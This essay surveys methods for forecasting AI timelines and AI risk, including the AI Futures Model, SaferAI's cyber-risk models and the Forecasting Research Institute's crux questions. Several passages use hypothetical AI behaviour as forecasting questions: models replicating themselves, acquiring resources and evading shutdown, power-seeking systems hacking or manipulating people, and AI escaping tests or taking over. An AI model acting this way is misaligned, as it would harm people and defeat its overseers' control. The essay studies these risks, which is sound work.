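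They also came to think that they had given superexponential growth too little weight. An AI system that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, and a horizon with a constant doubling time never becomes infinite. titotal objected that near the end of the curve the horizon would grow from a thousand years of work to ten thousand in about five weeks, with no obvious cause. The objection seems strong against this curve, but it doesn't show that doubling times will stay constant.

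Readers also wanted to know whether the model had produced the forecast or only illustrated it. One commenter suspected that the authors had adjusted the inputs until the results matched their intuitions. Lifland answered that he had tried not to, but "of course probably implicitly did to some extent", and agreed that the number of adjustable inputs was a reason for distrust. Muehlhauser's readers faced the same problem with his table on animal consciousness, but it can be harder to notice with a model because the output is calculated.

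The scenario may have been a good forecast despite the errors in the model. Events have so far moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced the old model in December 2025. The new one still extends METR's trend to estimate when AI will automate coding, but it also models what happens afterward. It separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. Once AI automates coding, projects can run experiments faster, but they still need enough compute to run them and people to choose good ones. When AI also matches the best human researchers' taste, it can do AI research without people, and the model then estimates how quickly AI would improve itself.

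The median forecast for a superhuman coder moved from 2027 or 2028 to about 2032. In one version of the comparison, the forecasters attribute about two years of a five-year delay to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research when it can do only part of the work. Slower growth in compute and staff, the limited supply of compute for experiments, and revised estimates of other inputs account for about a year each. The forecasters say that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence about AI did. If correcting a mistake in the model can move the date by several years, the forecast should have a wider margin of error than the simulations gave it, because they vary the model's inputs but not its equations.

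Readers can change the model's inputs on a public website and see a new date. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the inputs come from data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". The model's authors also adjust its output. Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for fully automated coding, which he moved to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range. He also mentioned private information that pointed to earlier dates, but readers can't evaluate that information.

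The authors corrected two of the published comparisons in January 2026. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead put the current doubling time of METR's horizon at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The choice of doubling time has a large effect on the forecast if the trend is exponential. Kokotajlo had calculated in December that, with his other inputs, a constant doubling time based on the longer trend would delay automated coding to 2034, while one of about four months would bring it in 2030.

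Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original paper on time horizons, thinks that the AI Futures Model depends too heavily on them. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he counts 33 adjustable inputs. One of them, which controls whether successive doublings get easier, can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. He doubts that time horizons are defined well enough for anyone to pin this input down. His own model has eight inputs and does not use time horizons. Its main equation gives the rate at which software improves:

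rate of improvement = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, S is how efficient software is, and f is the share of research that AI has automated. People do only the work that AI can't do, so when f is 50% each remaining task gets twice as much human effort, and when f is 99% it gets a hundred times as much. The exponent α limits how much this helps. At α = 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in effort makes software improve only about 2.5 times as fast. The exponent β represents how much harder further improvements become. As compute grows and software improves, f rises along an S-shaped curve towards 100% but never reaches it.

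The model's median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032. Kwa found that the date depends most on β and on how quickly better AI turns into more automation. He concludes that any reasonable model will give a date before 2036 for superhuman AI researchers unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. That conclusion is too strong for a model that took about 15 hours to build and whose inputs he calls educated guesses. He says that testing the model against the past is probably impossible, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

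A simple model is easier to check, and Kwa provides the notebook he used to run his. Kwa's model agrees with the AI Futures Model, but this is only weak confirmation because he started from that model, and the few people who build such models borrow heavily from one another.

### From a capability date to a risk

None of these models estimates the probability of harm. They include variables for compute, researchers and the difficulty of finding new ideas, but not for whether developers can control the systems they build, whether governments restrict those systems, or how well hospitals and power companies defend themselves. Earlier arrival of advanced AI probably raises the risk by leaving less time to prepare, as members of the LEAP panel argued, but a doubling time doesn't measure how much.

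The milestone may also be the wrong one for forecasting a particular harm. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI far short of general intelligence could be dangerous in cyberattacks or biological research. A forecaster concerned with those harms needs to know when AI will be able to help an attacker with specific steps, which may be years before it can replace a company's programmers. The risk of an AI takeover could arise later than that milestone, because a system that writes excellent code may still lack the ability or inclination to seize power.

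## Risk models that link capability to harm

In 2025 the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a benchmark (standard test) of 40 hacking puzzles. That score alone can't be used to predict how much damage criminals will do with such a system, because the damage also depends on how many of them use it, how often they attack, how well their targets are defended and how much each victim loses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats capability scores as an input to a risk model, whose output is the likelihood and size of harm, in units such as dollars a year.

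AI companies' safety rules mostly set thresholds for what a system can do, without estimating the harm that would follow. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compare the thresholds at which companies say a system poses a serious cyber risk. One of Microsoft's is "meaningful uplift" to a low- or medium-skilled attacker, where uplift means the advantage gained by using AI. Magic, a smaller developer, has a more specific definition that includes a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws. Meta starts with outcomes, such as widespread fraud, and works back to the capabilities needed to cause them. None of these three definitions gives a probability or an expected loss, so a company whose system crosses the threshold can't tell how much risk remains after it adds a safeguard.

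### The SaferAI method

The most detailed attempt to fill this gap comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The categories in the paper allow 560 combinations, so the modellers keep a few that are realistic, mostly common in the past, and likely to change with AI.
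2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these inputs for a world without AI, using statistics and incident reports. This is the baseline.
4. Pick a benchmark relevant to each input and rank its tasks by difficulty.
5. Ask experts what each input would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
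6. Fit a probability distribution to each answer and combine them by simulation.

The central calculation is short:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt a certain kind of attack twice a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success does $20 million of damage. (All the figures are invented.) The groups make 100 attempts, ten succeed, and the expected damage is $200 million a year. With AI, each group makes three attempts a year and 15% of them succeed, which raises the expected damage to $450 million. The number of attempts and the success rate each rise by half, so they contribute equally to the increase. Either change alone would have raised the expected damage to $300 million.

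Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a 10% error in any of them changes the result by 10%. The input that matters most is the one experts are least sure of in proportion to its size. Suppose they give these ranges for the world with AI:

| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Annual damage over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 50 | 40 to 60 | $360 million to $540 million |
| Attempts per group | 3 | 2 to 4 | $300 million to $600 million |
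| Chance of success | 15% | 10% to 20% | $300 million to $600 million |
| Damage per success | $20 million | $5 million to $100 million | $113 million to $2.25 billion |

The result is far more sensitive to damage per success than to any other input, so better data from insurers would improve this forecast more than another test of the AI system would.

The range for damage is also lopsided, since the highest value is much further from the best guess than the lowest is. For such ranges, Murray and colleagues use a distribution called PERT, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. Here the mean is about $31 million, which raises the expected total from $450 million to about $690 million. Multiplying only the best guesses would miss this increase. In the simulation, the modellers draw random values and multiply them, many times over, as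 Bates did. They can then estimate, for example, how likely expected damage is to exceed $1 billion a year.

Risk models usually estimate an attack's chance of success by breaking it into the steps the attacker has to complete. If all the steps are necessary, the model multiplies their probabilities, as Carlsmith did with his premises. If an attacker can use either of two independent routes, with chances of 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. Breaking an attack into steps shows which step holds attackers back, and so where a defence would help most. But experts may each imagine a different way of carrying out a narrowly defined step, so their combined estimates may not describe an attack that any of them had in mind.

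The baseline is the part of the model supported by the most data. A specialist reviews each baseline, and Murray and colleagues tested whether this review catches mistakes. They falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and sent all twelve to one reviewer, who objected to all three false ones. The test covered only one reviewer, but few forecasters test their checking procedures at all.

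The link from benchmark to uplift is weaker because no data connect success on a puzzle with success in a real attack, so it depends entirely on experts' judgement. For each input, experts consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Using the IDEA protocol, they estimate what the input would be if a given task were the hardest that the AI system could solve more than nine times out of ten. Afterwards, anyone can enter a new system's score and get an estimate without consulting the experts again, even for systems more capable than any that exist today.

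### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It used Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, which consists of 40 real software flaws. It compared the baseline with the best AI systems of October 2025 and with a hypothetical system that solves all the benchmark tasks.

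In seven of the nine scenarios, expected annual damage was higher with the AI of October 2025 than in the baseline, and it rose most for amateur phishing. The estimates were significantly higher still with the hypothetical system. Neither amateurs nor experts consistently gained more from AI. No single input explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

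Human experts estimated uplift in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to provide 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten inputs at each of five levels of difficulty, and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, the team used an AI system to simulate five experts.

This substitution seems to have affected the results. In the ransomware scenario, where the team had both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of the increase in total damage were much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the simulated experts' estimates were similarly low in the other eight scenarios, the results for those scenarios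 are too low.

The use of simulated experts may also explain why AI appeared to reduce the damage in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would slow attackers down or mislead them, but an intelligence service that found an AI tool unhelpful could stop using it. The simulated experts also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the mean even when the best guess stays the same. In the invented example, replacing the range of $5 million to $100 million with one of $10 million to $30 million cuts the mean damage from $31 million to $20 million. The reduction is therefore probably at least partly an artefact of the method.

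The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

Murray and colleagues warn against treating the results as a forecast of real risk or using the exact numbers to make decisions. They think comparisons between scenarios can still help defenders set priorities. Those comparisons also need some caution, because a quirk in the simulated experts' ranges made AI look helpful to defenders in two cases.

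The totals could be too high or too low. The models assume that attackers have full use of the AI system, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve, which raises the estimates. But the models also leave out some damage, which lowers the estimates. Their nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, and their ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, so they can miss rare but enormous losses. Suppose that one successful attack in a thousand in the invented example does $100 billion of damage. With 22.5 successes a year, this adds $2.25 billion to the expected annual damage, five times the original $450 million. Such an attack would occur only about once in 44 years, so past records might not include one.

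This is a serious limitation for studying the largest harms. SaferAI believes that its method also suits biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI, but it has tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. Modellers have no history of AI systems escaping human control from which to take a baseline, so they would have to guess every input for such a scenario, as Carlsmith did.

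For cybercrime, the method does well on most of the four tests for a forecast that outsiders can check. The harm has a unit and a time period, the premises are visible, and a reader who disagrees with an input can replace it. The method also produces predictions. One of the ransomware models implies that once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, attacks per group will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice. If that doesn't happen, the model is probably wrong. A rise would be harder to interpret, because AI systems and criminal tactics are changing quickly and attacks might have increased anyway. Murray and colleagues expect cleaner evidence from controlled trials that compare people with and without AI assistance, and they hope to register their predictions before the trials begin.

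### Inputs that move together

Multiplying average values gives the right expected damage only if the inputs are independent. Suppose nobody knows whether AI will help the 50 groups. If it does, each group will make four attempts a year and 20% will succeed. If it doesn't, each will make two attempts and 10% will succeed. At even odds, the averages are three attempts and 15%, as before, and multiplying them gives $450 million. But the two inputs rise or fall together, so the possible outcomes are $800 million and $200 million, which average $500 million. A model that drew the two inputs separately would also give the $800 million outcome a 25% chance instead of 50%.

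Such links are probably common. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper based partly on a workshop of 22 experts, point out that an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Most current models still assume that their inputs are independent. Allowing for every link quickly becomes impractical, since n inputs have n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The experts who struggled with ten inputs in the ransomware study would also have to judge 45 correlations, and errors in those judgements could cancel out the benefit of including them.

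SaferAI's modellers account for some of the links between estimates. Their experts estimate each step assuming that the previous one succeeded and that the AI's capabilities are the same throughout. The simulation also takes all its inputs from one expert at a time, so a pessimist's answers stay together, whereas Bates drew the answer for each step from a different respondent. But the models don't connect the chance of success with the number of attackers, although an easier crime would presumably attract more criminals. Simpler models have fewer links to miss, but readers can see fewer of their premises.

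### Networks for setting thresholds

A Bayesian network represents links between inputs directly, in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each variable. SaferAI's models are simple Bayesian networks, each following one type of attack against fixed defences. In their paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues propose using networks to decide when an AI system has become too dangerous. Their networks cover the wider situation, including defences, and combine evidence from tests, incidents and experts.

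An invented example shows how this could work. A regulator decides to act if the chance that losses from phishing will double within a year exceeds 20%. Analysts think there is a 30% chance that a new AI system gives criminals substantial help. They put the chance of losses doubling at 40% with that help and 5% without it, which makes 15.5% overall. A trial then finds that novices write much more convincing messages with the system. The analysts judge this result four times as likely if the system gives substantial help than if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance of substantial help rises from 30% to 63% and the overall risk rises to 27%, which is over the limit. If email companies then introduce a filter that cuts the chance of losses doubling with that help from 40% to 20%, the overall risk falls to about 14% and the regulator need not act.

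The regulator could not have included the filter so easily in SaferAI's current models. But the arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, so a standard network can't show criminals adapting to the filter and the email companies responding in turn. As with any network of claims, the number of probabilities needed grows fast, and there is little data to estimate them from. Jackson and colleagues use phishing as a case study but do not propose a definitive threshold. However good the network is, someone also has to make the political choice that 20% is the most society should tolerate.

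### Starting from the AI system

Both approaches can miss dangers that nobody thought to model. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to reduce this problem by adapting a method that engineers use for nuclear reactors and spacecraft. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for an AI system that people use for almost anything. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore have assessors go systematically through the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect, looking for harms that could come from incompetence as well as skill. The assessors trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible.

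The framework, as Murray and colleagues describe it, gives deliberately rough estimates. It multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. Assessors place the result in one of several broad bands, then combine it with the severity of the harm to get one of ten risk levels. Bands avoid false precision when the evidence is thin, but they can hide real improvements. If a band ran from 1% to 10%, a safeguard that cut a risk from 8% to 2% would leave the rating unchanged. Three broad probabilities also can't show which step of an attack is hardest.

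Murray and colleagues add that such a thorough search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The workshop paper is more favorable and calls the approach "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto co-wrote it, as did the lead authors behind the SaferAI method and the Bayesian-network proposal. A comparison by someone who hasn't proposed a method would be more convincing.

### A legal duty without an agreed method

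Governments have started to require this kind of analysis. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion of damage, and to publish the assessments. Both largely leave the choice of method to the developers. Jackson and colleagues report in the workshop paper that there is no consensus on which methods are state of the art.

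Researchers also disagree about how to structure a model. Besides Bayesian networks, they can use fault trees, which work backward from a disaster to its causes, or event trees, which work forward from a first failure. Nobody has established which method suits which risk, and two teams that model the same danger in different ways may struggle to compare their results. Some workshop participants doubted that detailed models are worth building with the data available, since detail can make guesses look more accurate than they are.

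Validation is the hardest problem because modellers have no past AI catastrophes to check their results against, and the models are meant to help prevent any. Participants in the workshop did not agree on what other evidence should count as sufficient. Controlled trials can test single steps, such as how much an AI system helps a novice. Modellers can also vary the inputs to see whether the conclusions hold, but conclusions that pass this test can still be wrong.

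The participants were moving towards agreement that the field needs several models instead of one. Weather forecasters routinely get better forecasts by averaging different models. They can also compare each model with yesterday's weather and give more weight to the ones that did well. Without such a check, agreement between AI risk models could mean only that their authors consulted the same experts. The workshop paper makes a more modest case that models with very different totals might still rank the same safeguard as most helpful, and this may be all a company needs to choose between them.

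To be assured that a system is safe enough to release, a regulator needs an upper limit on the risk. Participants noted that many current methods may give only a lower limit, because they cover a fraction of the ways things could go wrong. As long as "state of the art" has no agreed meaning, a developer could model a few scenarios, report a low total risk and claim to have followed the Code, and the regulator would have no accepted standard for challenging the method.

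## Finding the evidence that would change minds

Two people who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and 0.1% may never persuade each other by argument. But each can say what evidence from the next few years would change their forecast, and by how much. Forecasters use the word "crux" for a question whose answer would substantially change a forecast. Committing to cruxes in advance makes it harder for either person to explain the evidence away later.

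### How informative a question is

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 5% and thinks there is a 20% chance that some warning sign will appear by 2030. If it appears, she will raise her forecast to 15%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 2.5%. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%. Today's forecast has to equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely they are, so if she expects her forecast to rise on average, she should raise it now.

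Her forecast has a 20% chance of rising by ten points and an 80% chance of falling by 2.5, so on average it will move by four points. But percentage points understate changes in small probabilities. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, consider a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%, so they measure the "value of information" on a logarithmic scale. This formula reproduces the figures in their worked example:

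value of information = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q × log₁₀(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₁₀((1 − q)/(1 − p))

U is the catastrophe, C is the warning sign, and D(q, p) measures how far a forecast moves from p to q. For the forecaster above, D is 0.0305 if the sign appears and 0.0035 if it doesn't. The value of the question is therefore 0.2 × 0.0305 + 0.8 × 0.0035, or 0.0089.

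That number is hard to interpret by itself, so Rosenberg and colleagues divide it by the maximum possible value, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For a 5% risk, the maximum is −0.05 × log₁₀ 0.05 − 0.95 × log₁₀ 0.95, or 0.0862. The warning sign is about 10% as informative as learning the outcome for certain.

A more alarming event can be less informative if it is unlikely. If the sign would raise her forecast to 50% but had only a 1% chance of appearing, the question would be about 4% as informative as a perfect prediction. A government should still watch for such an event, but the forecaster can't expect to learn much by waiting for it.

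### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used this measure in an eight-week follow-up to its 2022 tournament, where months of argument had barely changed anyone's views. The follow-up was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change each side's mind.

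The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work and the median concerned participant 31. Pairs from opposite sides met by video every two weeks, summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Together with the researchers, they came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's work on four questions.

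The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps humanity below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public responded to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said.

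Because the institute picked people who disagreed, the size of the gap doesn't show how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general. The purpose was to find out why the gap persisted. Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations:

1. The groups had not engaged with or understood each other's arguments.
2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
3. They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
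4. They disagreed about matters more basic than AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched. One notable exception was that the sceptics left out the concerned group's argument that survival requires many things to go right, which Soares had also made against Carlsmith. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed the omission. Some participants on each side also felt that the other side had misunderstood them.

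Other adversarial collaborations don't reliably change minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the researchers surveyed described a change in beliefs, 24% described no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Participants in the AI project discussed existing arguments and collected no new data about AI, so they had less reason to change their minds than scientists who run an experiment together.

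### Closer over a thousand years

There was more support for the idea that the groups disagreed about the longer run. At a participant's suggestion, the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. It also extended the period to a thousand years. The median forecasts were:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
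|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| All thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures for the separate periods can add up to more than 30% because they are medians.)

Two changes to the question, counting milder disasters and allowing a longer period, account for this convergence. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final forecast was about 170 times the sceptics', a gap of 20 percentage points. Counting milder disasters by the same deadline cut the ratio to about five but widened the gap to 27 points. Only the longer period brought the groups closer on both measures, to a ratio of 1.3 and a gap of ten points.

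Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics expected that robots would lag behind software and that some important tasks would still need people. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

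This finding matters for policy, since several sceptics thought their own low forecasts were still worryingly high. But it is unlikely to settle the dispute soon, because nobody can check a forecast for 2450.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found signs of a more basic disagreement. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about researchers in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said the answer would not affect their forecast at all.

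The researchers add that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that this may come from the position the group was defending. Someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, while someone who doesn't can point to the historical record.

### The best question and the gap it would leave

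Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement. The table gives median answers to some of the questions about events by 2030. Without any of these events, the starting medians were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Risk of catastrophe if it does (concerned / sceptics) |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
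| Developers try to disable or destroy an AI system after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.2% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |

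The METR question was the best at narrowing disagreement, ranking first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, but it would not change the concerned group's median, because some members of that group thought catching the danger early would be reassuring.

The calculation for the median pair, given the aliases Blake and Yael, shows that even this question would do little to bring them into agreement. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If the finding is made, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30.3 points. If it isn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and Blake's would barely change, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points.

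Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a 22% chance, and weighting the two gaps by that chance gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they calculate a 5.35% reduction on a logarithmic scale and then apply it to the 22.7-point gap. On either calculation, resolving the question would narrow the gap by only about one point on average.

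If Blake and Yael had agreed on the chance of the finding, the expected gap between their forecasts could not have shrunk. Each person's present forecast is the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later, so if both use the same probability for the finding, the average difference between them stays the same. A crux can narrow the expected gap only if the two sides also disagree about what will happen in the near term. Yael's probability for the finding is higher than the combined estimate, so if that estimate is right, her worry will probably ease.

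The sceptics' low starting point also limits how far they can expect to move. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

The result is less discouraging than it looks. For another pair, the same METR question would remove 23% of the disagreement. The institute also didn't ask how people would update if several events happened together, which might move sceptics much further than any one of them.

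The forecasts may be unreliable. The researchers asked twice about two incidents in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if such incidents happened. After an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's starting forecast. Participants also disagreed about which way some evidence pointed. Ten said that economic growth of more than 15% in a single year by 2070 would raise their forecast of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference.

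### Better questions from interviews

The institute also tested a way of finding better cruxes. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that probability. They could also assume that one event had happened and name a later one that would matter in that case. The answers form a branching diagram, or tree, which is a simple form of the Bayesian networks that risk modellers use.

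The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise definitions. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will take over administrative decisions in a way that harms many people. The answer would be yes if, in one country, they froze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year.

Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. The most informative, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response to them, scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

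Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the others. If the two kinds were equally informative, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. For questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but that difference was not statistically significant.

With eight forecasters, one person can change an average a lot. A question that scored 50% for one forecaster and zero for the other seven would average 6.25%, almost the same as the best question in the study. The eight were also relatively sceptical about AI risk, while the experts were highly concerned, so the study can't separate the effect of forecasting skill from the effect of prior views. The comparison also favoured the interviews, because people on forecasting websites choose questions that interest them, and most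 aren't trying to learn about extinction in 2100.

The study still gives some reason to think that asking people what would change their minds works better than using popular questions. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that their method took a lot of work and suggest shorter interviews with one or two questions each.

### Applying the cruxes to events

Most questions in the adversarial collaboration have deadlines around 2030. In 2026, an event may already have settled one of these as yes, but it is too early to settle any of them as no. Deciding whether an event counts requires reading the question's wording closely.

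The METR question is whether METR or a project with similar aims will conclude that leading models can devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". The rapid growth in METR's time horizons doesn't answer it, because a long horizon doesn't show that a system can do any of these things. If AI agents escaped from a test and broke into other computers, that would be evidence about some of these abilities, but a yes requires a conclusion that models have all three. One sceptic, given the alias James, said in advance that a yes might not worry him much, since models might have the abilities "only barely".

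The question about disabling a power-seeking system is easier to satisfy. The system must have cost at least $10 million to develop, and its developers must try to disable or destroy it after it does something on a list that includes hacking, taking over large amounts of computing power and manipulating people. Someone would still have to decide whether stopping one run of a model counts as disabling it. Even a clear yes would raise the median sceptic's forecast only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

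Government action can look like a crux without being one. One question was about enforced international agreements to halt AI research for at least six months, which would lower the concerned group's median to 9%. The US government's suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 doesn't fit that description, because the government acted alone and restricted the use of AI, not research. Another question was whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before their release. California's SB 53 probably doesn't count because it is a state law, and the median member of each group said that a yes would make no difference.

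Outsiders also can't easily check whether participants update as they said they would. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository contains the study's code and every participant's conditional forecasts, so anyone can recompute the results. But the participants appear under aliases, so a reader can't match someone's later public statements to their earlier forecasts unless that person reveals their alias.

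There is already some reason to doubt that people can predict how their forecasts will change. Concerned participants often expected specific AI policies to have little effect on their forecasts, yet a few lowered theirs substantially during the project because policymakers had started to pay attention. McCaslin and colleagues propose returning to their forecasters when questions begin to resolve in 2030, which would test such predictions directly.

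### Common ground between two opposed camps

Opponents can also look for what they both expect. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had criticised estimates of existential risk, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They argued that AI would bring gradual economic growth, as earlier inventions had, whereas *AI 2027* predicted that it would transform the world within a decade. The essay's companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, discusses why a "middle ground" between the two is hard to find.

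In November 2025, authors from both sides nevertheless published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agree that AI will mostly behave like a normal technology, a tool that people use, unless and until a strong form of artificial general intelligence arrives. According to a published abstract, they also expect AI to reach the top of existing benchmarks by about 2028 without being able to automate the corresponding work. They expect it to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks, and to remain unsuitable for uses that demand very high reliability, until at least 2029.

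These shared forecasts can be wrong, and both sides would have to explain why if AI handled routine work reliably in 2028. But they are poor cruxes, just as a question whose answer Blake and Yael both expected could not have helped them converge. If both sides give the same probability to AI's failures in 2029, seeing those failures won't, on average, bring their forecasts for the following decade closer together.

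It is more useful to look at where the two views' expectations differ. According to the Asterisk statement, *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research. Evidence of how much research speeds up as AI does more of it could therefore distinguish the two views. If *AI 2027* is right, though, the clearest evidence would come when there was little time left to act on it.

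## AI systems as forecasters of AI risk

The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours on it, whereas an AI forecaster can answer a question in minutes. It consists of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and a program that takes the model through a research procedure:

1. The program splits the question into parts and has copies of the model search the web for each.
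2. The model looks for evidence, including how often similar events have happened, and gives a probability.
3. The program repeats this several times, sometimes with models from different companies.
4. It combines the answers, and may adjust the result if earlier forecasts were too confident or too cautious.

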